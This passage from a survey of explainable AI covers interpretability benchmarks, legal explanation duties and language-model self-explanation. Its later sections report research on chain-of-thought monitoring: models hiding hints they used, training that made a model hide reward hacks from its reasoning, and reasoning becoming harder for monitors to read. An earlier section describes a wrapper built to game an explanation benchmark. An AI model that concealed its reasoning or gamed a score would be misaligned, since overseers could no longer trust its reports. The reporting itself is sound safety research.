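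The John neuron has two jobs if a job is defined by the neuron's inputs, but only one if it is defined by the output. The output description, "adds John", would not tell a user why the model is representing passwords. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represent related concepts, so a person can interpret them, but no single neuron contains the fact.

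In practical tests, neurons had some of the same weaknesses as SAEs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. However, neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they need no second network. All of these studies used models with public weights. Outsiders do not know whether the techniques would work on the laboratories' own models, as *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes.

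### Why the evidence went unchallenged for six years

*Zoom In*, published in March 2020, gave a single circuit as its example of superposition in a real image network. InceptionV1's weights were public, so anyone could have looked for a later neuron that recovered the car signal from the dog neurons. If Cammarata is right that there is none, the error lasted more than six years because researchers treated the circuit as an illustration of a convincing idea instead of a claim that needed checking. The idea was convincing partly because many neurons did look impossible to understand, and the toy models showed that superposition could be the reason.

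Because of the same toy models, the superposition hypothesis does not depend on the car circuit. Superposition may still be common in language models even if it was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. But it is difficult to test there, because Shi and colleagues' definition requires researchers to recover the internal features, and nobody knows in advance what those are in a trained network. Researchers have had to estimate them with tools such as SAEs, which many adopted because they already believed in superposition.

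The field deserves credit for labelling its original claims speculative, and for the fact that one of the researchers who made them went back to check them. This was possible because the weights were public. Nobody outside a company could recheck a claim about a secret model in the same way. However, Cammarata's alternative has a similar weakness. Almost any two uses of a neuron can look related to someone looking for a connection, and it is easy to invent a story afterwards about how the neuron branched out. A fair test would fix the cut-off and the meaning of "one job" before anyone looked at the neurons, and would have judges rate random combinations of neurons without knowing which were which. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90% claim.

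## 2021–2026: attempts to agree on definitions, tests and legal rules

Explainable AI researchers have never agreed on what an explanation is or which tests it must pass. For example, they disagree about how many neurons are interpretable partly because they disagree about what counts as one job for a neuron. Since 2021, researchers have tried to tally how papers test their methods, build shared benchmarks and write standards. Meanwhile, European judges and lawmakers have been deciding when a company owes someone an explanation.

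### How papers test their methods

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing. About 58% included a numerical evaluation, and 22% ran a user study. Fewer than a quarter of those user studies, or about 5% of all the papers, involved subject-matter experts.

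Examples are weak evidence because authors can pick the best ones and readers can judge only whether an example is plausible, not whether it is faithful.

Numerical tests do not always avoid this problem. Nauta and colleagues sorted the tests by twelve properties that an explanation might need. Coherence, or agreement with what people already believe, was one of the two properties that papers measured most often. Many papers therefore gave a numerical score for plausibility. Practice slowly improved over the period, as numerical tests became more common and purely anecdotal papers became rarer, but the share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20%.

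Moshkovitz and colleagues studied 617 papers published between 2023 and 2025 at three machine learning conferences, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR. They found that 77% proposed a new method, 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and 11% included a user study. The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper's claims. They checked 25 of its answers and agreed with 22.

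A 12% error rate matters a lot for small percentages. If the model were wrong equally often on every question, it would label about 12% of papers as having a user study even if none had one. Its mistakes are probably less evenly spread, since a user study is easy to recognise, but the two 11% figures are better read as "few" than as measurements. The 77% figure is more reliable, because correcting for the same error rate would raise it to about 86%.

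Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) give the lowest estimate, in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database, searched the titles and abstracts for signs of a test with people, and read the 253 papers that matched. Of these, 128 included such a test.

| Survey | Papers covered | Share that tested with people |
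|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method, 2014–2020 | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from three conferences, 2023–2025 | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 from a general database | 0.7% |

The true share for the database is almost certainly higher than 0.7%. The search matched only titles or abstracts that contained a word such as "human" or "user" closely followed by one such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". The word "study" was not on the list, so the search would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues point out that even if the true share were ten times higher, only 7% of papers would have tested with people.

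They read the matching papers and removed 16 that were off topic. Of the remaining 237, 109 had no test with people, although their titles or abstracts had suggested one. Some authors argued that their method was explainable by design and needed no test. Of the 128 papers with a test, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some asked participants little more than whether they found the system explainable. Research on placebo explanations has shown that such answers reveal little about whether people have learned anything.

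### What users of explanation methods do

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. They excluded nine of the 43 respondents because they had used only interpretable models. Among the other 34 respondents, 18 had chosen their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and only ten because rigorous research supported it.

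Even so, 26 of the 34 reported that the method had helped them moderately or significantly, while 15 did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Both answers make sense if people used explanations to get ideas about their data or to find bugs, since they could then check each idea another way. But some may have felt helped by explanations that misled them, like the data scientists who confidently misread SHAP plots.

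The sample was small, and 24 of the 34 respondents worked at universities, so the survey provides little evidence about banks or hospitals. Moshkovitz and colleagues also warn of selection bias, because people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. Only three respondents wanted explanations in order to comply with regulations.

### Competing definitions and a checklist

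Without a definition of explanation, researchers can claim almost any result as a success. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four definitions from software engineering. One counts information about a system as an explanation only if it makes any representative of its target group understand some aspect of that system. Another requires only that the information contribute to one recipient's understanding. A bank's refusal letter that baffles most applicants but makes sense to a retired banker would be an explanation under the second definition but not the first.

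The other two definitions differ over whether an explanation needs a stated goal. Leue and colleagues draw on three of the four for their definition, which includes a target group, a context and a goal. Their first version does not explicitly require the information to be correct, and they later propose adding that.

Nauta and colleagues define an explanation as an understandable presentation of a model's "reasoning, functioning and/or behavior". By this definition, the rule "refuse people who rent" would count as an explanation of the bank's model described earlier, because it matched nearly all of the model's behaviour, even though it gave a refused applicant a false reason.

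Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers have worked in the wrong order, inventing methods before deciding what the methods were for. They propose a checklist of five questions for every paper. Here it is applied to a method that tells refused loan applicants what to change:

| Question | An answer that passes | An answer that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Is the goal precisely defined? | Find the smallest feasible change that would reverse the refusal | Find "human-understandable concepts", without defining a concept |
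| Could an experiment prove the claim wrong? | Yes, if the bank's model still refuses after the change | No, the authors treat the claim as self-evident |
| Does a test of faithfulness match the goal? | Make the change and run the model again | Show a picture of the explanation |
| Is there a concrete use? | Applicants decide what to change | It "helps trust" |
| Did the intended users test it? | Applicants used it to plan a new application | The authors report only automatic scores |

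The last two questions are needed because a method can do well on the first three and still be useless. It may be true that the bank would have approved an applicant if she had been ten years younger, but she can't act on that. The checklist has no pass marks, so two reviewers could still disagree about whether a test was good enough. Its main benefit would be that authors have to write down a claim that someone else can check. Moshkovitz and colleagues do not expect one paper to meet every criterion, but they cite earlier work that meets each one separately.

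### What attribution benchmarks measure

A benchmark gives every method the same test, so that researchers can compare their scores. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Quantus*, collected tests for feature attributions into a software toolkit. Their comparison with other toolkits counts 27 tests in six categories:

| Category | Tests | What earns a good score |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 9 | Changing the inputs ranked as important changes the output most |
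| Robustness | 4 | Nearly identical inputs get nearly identical explanations |
| Localisation | 6 | The highlighted pixels lie on the object |
| Complexity | 3 | The explanation uses few inputs |
| Randomisation | 2 | The explanation changes when researchers randomise the labels or the model |
| Axioms | 3 | The method has properties such as completeness |

A bad explanation can easily do well in most of these categories. A program that answered "income" for every loan applicant would get excellent scores for robustness and complexity without consulting the model, but it would fail the randomisation tests. This is a good reason to run several kinds of test, though someone then has to decide how much each kind matters. Hedström and colleagues write that no single test suits every task, and that results can depend heavily on settings such as the colour that replaces a deleted pixel.

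Tests in the same category can disagree too. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, applied 20 tests to 17 methods on several kinds of images and 3D data, a total of 7,560 combinations. For four of the methods, including DeepLIFT and the covering of patches, the tests' agreement on a method's rank was significantly better than chance in only about 27% of cases on ordinary images. A researcher can therefore make many methods look good or bad by choosing which one or two tests to report.

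The tests of complexity almost always agreed with one another, but they rated Grad-CAM maps as more complex than maps of scattered dots. Klein and colleagues think this is a mistake, because the tests count every pixel separately, while a person sees a Grad-CAM map as one or two simple blobs. Agreement between tests therefore doesn't prove that they measure the right thing.

Some benchmarks try to compare explanations with a known correct answer. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, did this for tables of data, using models that compute a weighted sum of the inputs and treating the weights as the correct explanation. One dataset came from FICO's 2018 credit competition, which Rudin's team had entered with an interpretable model. The rank correlations between the explanations and the weights were:

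| Method | Rank correlation with the model's weights |
|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.946 |
| SHAP | 0.291 |
| Random numbers | 0.002 |

Plain gradients always pass this test, because the slope of a weighted sum with respect to an input is that input's weight. SHAP does badly because it measures how far each input moves a particular score from the average. Suppose a bank's score is 3 × savings + 2 × income, in units of £10,000. The average applicant has £10,000 in savings and an income of £30,000. Another applicant has the same savings and an income of £60,000. The weights rank savings first, and an extra £10,000 of savings would raise her score more than an extra £10,000 of income. But SHAP gives savings 3 × (1 − 1) = 0 and income 2 × (6 − 3) = 6, because only her income differs from the average. Both rankings are correct, but the benchmark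 counts SHAP's as an error because it doesn't match the weights.

The perfect score for Integrated Gradients has a similar cause. The benchmark must have used a version that doesn't multiply by each input's distance from the baseline, because the full method includes that step and would not reproduce the weights. A reader who saw only the table could easily conclude that the full method beats SHAP.

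Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object that such benchmarks compare every applicant's explanation with the same list of weights, although explanations of individual decisions should differ. Several of the scores also use only the order and sign of the weights. An explanation therefore gets the same score whether the two weights are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98, even though one input has nearly all the influence in the first case.

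A test called AXE needs no known correct explanation. It measures how well the inputs that an explanation ranks highest can predict the model's output across real cases. This avoids artificial inputs, which are a serious weakness of tests that delete parts of the input. But an input can predict the output without the model using it. In the data of the bank whose model uses only savings, everyone with savings also owns a home, so an explanation that named home ownership would get a perfect score. AXE measures whether an explanation helps people predict a model, which is useful, but it does not measure faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg defined it.

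### Raising a score without improving the explanation

A measure often becomes less reliable once people try to improve it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how easily this could happen to ERASER, a benchmark for explanations that highlight words. One of its scores, comprehensiveness, is

confidence in the answer for the full text − confidence after deleting the highlighted words

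Suppose a model is 70% confident that a film review is positive, and 40% confident once the highlighted words are removed. The comprehensiveness score is 0.3. Texts with missing words are easy to recognise, so the researchers trained a second program to detect them and wrapped it around the model. The model answered as usual for ordinary reviews, but when the program detected a review with its highlighted words removed, it set the confidence to zero. In this example, that would raise the score to 0.7.

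On a set of film reviews, this trick raised the average comprehensiveness of attention weights from 0.18 to 0.89. Neither the model's accuracy on ordinary reviews nor the highlighted words changed. With the wrapper, even randomly highlighted words got a higher total score than LIME's highlights did without it.

Few researchers would cheat on purpose, as Hsia and colleagues did, but a team that trained a model to score well on the benchmark could get a similar result by accident. This is because the score depends on how the model treats damaged texts that no user would give it. The scores are therefore safer for comparing explanations of one fixed model than for comparing systems that their developers have tuned to score well on the benchmark.

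### Benchmarks for internal features

Researchers who study a network's internal workings built shared tests later. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 sparse autoencoders on eight measures. Some are standard, such as how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs activations and how few internal features it needs. Others are closer to practical tasks, such as whether a few features are enough to detect a concept and whether switching features off stops a classifier from relying on a misleading pattern.

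Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that scored better on the usual measures did not reliably score better on the practical ones. One SAE design was slightly worse at reconstruction but much better at keeping concepts apart, so researchers who compared SAEs only by reconstruction might have rejected it. The benchmark shows which SAEs are useful for the chosen tasks, some of which depend on concepts that people named in advance. It cannot show whether an SAE has found the features that a language model actually uses, because nobody has a list of those features.

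The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), has one part for finding circuits and another for finding where a network stores a particular quantity. To score a circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and calculate

(circuit's performance − performance with everything disabled) / (full model's performance − performance with everything disabled)

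If the full model scores 10, the disabled one 2 and the circuit 8, the result is 6/8 = 0.75. A circuit can score above 1 if the parts left out were making the model worse. That is good if the aim is to find the parts that help with a task, but bad if the aim is to describe the model accurately, including its mistakes. MIB therefore scores the two aims separately, unlike most attribution benchmarks.

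In the second part, SAE features did no better than the network's ordinary activations, while methods trained with labelled examples did best. MIB covers only a few short tasks, such as simple arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, for which researchers already have an idea of the steps involved. A high-scoring circuit also may not be the only correct one, since Méloux and colleagues found dozens of perfect circuits in a tiny network.

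### Technical standards

Standards bodies have mostly written down what an explanation should be like and left the choice of test to others. In 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*:

- **Explanation:** the system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended users can understand them.
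- **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output.

User studies roughly measure whether a system meets the second principle, and tests of faithfulness roughly measure whether it meets the third. NIST is right to separate the two. The letter that gave renting as the reason for turning down an applicant would satisfy the second principle but violate the third. However, the principles are voluntary, and NIST names no test or score for checking whether a system meets them.

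IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard for autonomous systems also published in 2021 by an international engineering association, comes closer to a test. It defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, accident investigators and safety certifiers. One level for users requires that they can ask the system why it has just done something, and a higher level requires that they can ask what it would do in a given situation. An inspector can check whether a robot has such a function, but requiring an answer is much weaker than requiring a faithful one.

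The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TS 6254 in 2025. It describes explanation methods that could meet the aims of different groups, such as developers, policymakers and end users. It sets no score that an explanation has to reach, and an engineer could follow it and still have to choose between LIME and SHAP when they give different explanations for the same loan decision.

### Legal duties to explain

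The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, mentions a right to an explanation only in its introductory text, which is not binding. Its binding articles give people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers argued for years about whether this gave people a right to an explanation of a particular decision made about them.

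The EU Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her too great a risk in an automated assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

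The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. This comes closer than any of the other rules to a claim someone can test. If the agency tells her that she would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill, an expert with access to the model can rerun it with that input changed. But the court offered this as one acceptable form of explanation, did not require anyone to run the check, and did not settle which of several true statements the agency should choose.

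The ruling also requires a company that considers the information a trade secret to give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. That would have helped in the dispute about COMPAS, where outsiders could only guess whether the model used race. However, the right covers only decisions that a machine makes alone and that have serious effects. The court had widened that category somewhat in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

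The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, goes further in one respect, because its right to an explanation also covers decisions people make based on an AI system's output. Article 86 entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, but only if the decision seriously affects the person and no other EU law already gives the same right.

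In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It is less clear when people can first rely on Article 86, because it is in a different chapter from those duties but covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

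The Act does not name a test that an explanation must pass. An analysis by Walke and colleagues, cited by Leue and colleagues, found its rules so abstract that it is hard to derive specific measures from them. A bank could give an applicant a clear and meaningful list of SHAP values without anyone checking whether those values answer her question.

Under American rules that are not specific to AI, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific, principal reasons. It may not simply say that the applicant's score was too low. Lenders usually list up to four reasons. This requirement is more concrete than the European wording, but there is no agreed way to calculate which reasons are principal. In the example with weights for savings and income, the principal reason depends on whether the lender compares the applicant with the average or asks what would change her score fastest.

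### Whether one standard could serve everyone

The history of image recognition is the best argument for common standards. The ImageNet contest tested every entry on the same pictures and measured the same error rate, so everyone could see in 2012 that deep networks were better. Rawal and colleagues cite ImageNet as a model for explainable AI. DARPA's programme had no such shared test. Its teams worked on different problems, so after four years nobody could rank their methods. A hospital choosing between two explanation tools today has little more evidence for comparing them.

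But ImageNet had correct labels and a single purpose, while explanations serve different purposes for different people. An applicant wants to know what to change, an engineer where the bug is, and a regulator whether the model used race. A method can be good for one of them and bad for another, as SHAP's low score on a test of weights shows. A single ranking would push developers towards the question its designers had in mind. Moshkovitz and colleagues reject a universal benchmark for this reason, although they list what the "ImageNet" for explainable AI would be as an open problem.

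Users' preferences vary too. Stefanowski describes a survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations for pictures of animals. Overall they preferred a network that compares parts of a picture with learned examples, which is related to the bird classifiers that Rudin's group built. But they preferred another method for the bison, and that method nearly tied for the elephant. People with no experience of explainable AI generally preferred this second method. The survey measured what people liked, so it is a reason to vary how developers present explanations, but not how strictly they check whether an explanation is true.

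Both sides can have much of what they want if standards apply to the questions that explanations answer instead of the methods that produce them. "Would this change have reversed the decision?" has a correct answer for any model that someone can run, whoever is asking. So does "How far did this input move the score from the average?", once people agree on how to calculate the average and remove an input. A standard could require every explanation to state its question, its baseline and the result of a test that matches the question. That would stop a developer from presenting the answer to one question as the answer to another, though it would not show which question a user needs answered.

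Researchers still need experiments with people to find out which explanations help which users. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose using those experiments to check the automatic scores. If loan officers catch more of a model's mistakes when its explanations score higher for faithfulness, developers could use that score as a proxy for usefulness in that job. If they don't, the score may still measure something real, but it doesn't show whether the explanations help loan officers. Doshi-Velez and Kim called for similar evidence in 2017 when they proposed a table of methods and real tasks, which researchers still didn't have in 2026.

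## 2022–2026: language models that explain themselves in words

Most benchmarks and laws about explanation assume that a model produces a single result, such as a credit score or a label for a picture. A language model writes its answer one token at a time and computes a new set of probabilities for each. Explaining a 500-token reply to a 1,000-token question by feature attribution would take more than 500,000 scores, because each token the model writes also becomes an input to later ones. If a model recommends the cheaper of two flats and then gives its reasons, feature attribution may trace those reasons mostly to the word "cheaper" in its own reply.

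Inputs also interact. Suppose a contract gives the same deadline in two places, and someone asks a model for the date. Deleting either mention leaves the answer unchanged, so a method that deletes one passage at a time gives both mentions a score of zero. Shapley values would give each mention half the credit, but they would also split the credit equally if the model had needed both mentions to answer.

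Even perfect attribution scores would leave out what the model inferred. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", an attribution might highlight "legs", "spins" and "webs". It can't score "spider", because that word isn't in the prompt, but a reader would most want to see the step where the model works out that the animal is a spider.

In 2022, researchers at Google found that large language models solved more problems when prompted to write intermediate steps before answering. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have trained models to write these steps, called a chain of thought, at length. A chain of thought looks like an explanation, and it is part of the calculation because the model uses it as input when writing the answer. But attention weights were also part of the calculation, and that did not settle whether they explained anything.

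### Planting a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether chains of thought mention hints that influence a model's answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with added hints. The hint was either a set of worked examples before the question in which the right answer was always (A), or a remark that the user favoured a certain answer. If a model changes its answer when only the hint has changed, the hint caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

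The hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 tasks. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations for answers that agreed with the hint, and only one mentioned it. The others gave ordinary-looking arguments for the wrong option.

Models trained to reason at length did better, but not well. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and a message offering the answer from unauthorised access to a computer system. They counted how often the reasoning acknowledged a hint that the model had used:

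| Hint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all six kinds | 25% | 39% |
| Answer from unauthorised access | 41% | 19% |

Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions. Training Claude to get more answers right on hard problems made it mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

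These rates show that the reasoning often omits a cause of the answer, but they don't show that the rest of the reasoning is false. They also come from a setting that makes omission easy. A model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the hint to use it.

### Cutting and altering the reasoning

Another test checks whether the written steps affect the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) either cut a model's reasoning short and made the model answer at once, or inserted a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on what the researchers removed or changed.

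The results varied widely between tasks. On three of eight sets of multiple-choice questions, two of them school science tests, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On a set of algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. Larger models relied less on their reasoning on most tasks, presumably because they could already answer without it.

Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning helped only by giving the model more tokens in which to compute. They replaced it with a row of dots, which did not improve performance. Rewording the reasoning did no harm, which suggests that the useful information was in its ordinary meaning rather than in a code hidden in the phrasing.

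A model's answer can depend on its written steps and still have a cause that those steps omit. For example, a hint may lead a model to write a bad argument for option (A) and then choose (A) because of that argument. The model would pass Lanham's test because its answer depends on the written steps, but it would fail Turpin's because those steps don't mention the hint.

### Explanation or evidence

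Fazl Barez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that researchers should not treat written reasoning as an account of the model's computation. A network does many things in parallel, while a text presents steps in sequence. The circuit-tracing work on Claude 3.5 Haiku provides an example, although the model gave its explanation after the answer. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which was plausible but unfaithful to what the network had done.

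In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) defend a more modest use of written reasoning, in which a second program reads an AI agent's reasoning for signs that the agent intends to misbehave. They accept that such monitoring will miss some cases and could stop working as models change. They are optimistic mainly because a network can do only a limited amount of work before it writes its next token, so on a hard enough task it has to store intermediate results in its written reasoning.

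So the hint tests, which use questions a model can answer without writing anything, are weak evidence about a long plan to break into a computer system. Some evidence supports this view. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that monitors which read the reasoning caught more misbehaviour than monitors which saw only the agent's actions, and that longer reasoning was usually more revealing.

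The two positions are compatible. A monitor can catch misconduct from one incriminating sentence, even if the rest of the text leaves out most of what happened, though the absence of such a sentence doesn't prove that an agent has done nothing wrong. A refused loan applicant needs the actual reasons, and a chain of thought that omits three-quarters of the hints a model used can't be relied on to provide them.

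### Models that need to write less

The case for monitoring depends on models being unable to do hard tasks without writing out their reasoning, but by late 2026 they could do more of these tasks without it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what that reasoning contains. Both abilities should make the reasoning less revealing. The ability to work without written reasoning improved as perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how unsure a model is about the next token, and developers try to lower it in every new model, so the ordinary way of improving models also makes written reasoning less necessary. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that its models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

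Design changes can have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs activations through the same layers several times and so does more computation before each token. In OpenAI's own tests, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information than that of earlier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models, many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

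Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a safety document for Google's Gemini 4 Argon about a small experimental run in which training put pressure on the reasoning. The researchers looked for reward hacks, which earn a high score without doing the task properly. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while mentions of hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%, so anyone judging the run by its reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

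Training may also be able to make a model's reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for reasoning that contains as much information as possible about its eventual output. The method made reasoning substantially more informative again in models where other training had made it uninformative, and it helped monitors predict the behaviour of ordinary models on three benchmarks. This helps monitoring but doesn't ensure faithfulness, because reasoning that states the output in advance is very informative about it and may still give the wrong reasons for it.

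### The Jacobian lens

If a model does more of its work without writing it out, its activations are the obvious place to look. Researchers were already studying activations with sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, but the results took a lot of work to interpret. In 2026, Anthropic introduced two tools that turn activations directly into words.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe the simpler of them, the Jacobian lens. It extends an older technique, the logit lens, which takes activations from the middle of a network and applies the final step that normally turns the last layer's activations into a score for every token. The logit lens assumes that the middle layers arrange information in the same way as the last one. Often they don't, so the Jacobian lens first translates:

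J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(middle)

token scores = W × J × h(middle)

In this formula, which leaves out some rescaling, h is a layer's list of activations and W is the network's final step. J is a table of slopes like those in a saliency map, but they measure how changes in the middle of the network affect its end, rather than how changes in the input affect the output. Gurnee and colleagues average the slopes over a thousand texts, and over the current and later positions in each. The averaging is meant to pick out what an activation generally makes the model more likely to write, whatever the current text is about.

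Suppose a middle layer has two activations, (0, 2). In the last layer, the first number is the score for "spider" and the second is the score for "eight". The logit lens treats (0, 2) as last-layer scores and gives "eight". But if the later layers usually move the second number to the first position, multiplying by J produces (2, 0), and the Jacobian lens gives "spider".

For the prompt about the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues then replaced only the "spider" part of the activations with "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, this type of swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

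Swapping the animals worked earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, by about 17% of the network's depth. This supports the view that the model identified the animal first and then used it to find the number, and it is much stronger evidence than a readout that merely looks sensible. If the direction for "spider" had contained a bit of "eight", so that swapping it simply inserted a new answer, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

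The lens still misses most of what is in the activations. The part it can express never accounted for more than 10% of their variation. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the model broke its lines at roughly the right width, although no character count appeared in the lens until someone asked for one.

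A blank readout is therefore not evidence that the model lacks information or isn't using it. A monitor that relied only on the lens could miss anything the model does automatically. The lens also reads out single tokens, so it works poorly for concepts that take several. Its readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the noise to positions in the text with erratic slopes. Their version sorts activations into clusters, computes separate slopes for each and largely discards the bad clusters. It found hidden intermediate steps more reliably.

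Outsiders could check some of this work. Anthropic published invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, one of which replicates some of the findings on a model with public weights. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic also requested, accepts the main claims and predicts that the lens will have limited but useful practical applications, such as generating hypotheses about odd behaviour.

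### Natural-language autoencoders

The Jacobian lens gives a list of words and leaves the reader to connect them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, wanted whole sentences. They used two copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the activations at a single token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The other, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to recreate the activations. Training minimises

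‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original list of activations and ĥ is the recreated one. A sparse autoencoder works on the same principle, but here the layer in the middle is a piece of English.

That formula does not require the English to make sense, and in some early runs the explanations turned into gibberish that the reconstructor could still decode. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries written by another model, which was given a text and asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of it. After this stage, the reconstructions captured about 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and further training raised the figure to 60–80%. Paraphrasing the finished explanations or translating them into French made little difference to the reconstructions, so the explanations do not seem to have relied on a hidden code.

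Some of the explanations led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and before anything in the question suggested Russian, as if the model were treating the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in Russian. They searched the training data and found such examples.

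The researchers also edited explanations to test whether the model's behaviour would change to match. Opus 4.6 had used the word "rabbit" to complete a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot. The researchers changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. Opus 4.6 then switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of the lines were odd.

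But the explanations also included false claims, such as quotations that were not in the text and names of kings who did not appear in it. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Claims were right more often when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the explanations for themes and checking anything important by another method.

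Readers can easily catch a false claim about the text by checking the text, but they have no comparable way to check a claim that the model suspects a test or wants to mislead a grader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser could infer more than the activations contain. It is a language model that learned its task from another model's guesses about what a language model might be thinking, so it should be good at producing plausible explanations. Accurate reconstruction gives only limited protection against this. If the activations encode "Russian", a sentence about the model's fixation on the user's Russian origins may help the reconstructor only because it contains the word "Russian". When the researchers deleted single claims, losing a true one hurt reconstruction more than losing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims to believe.

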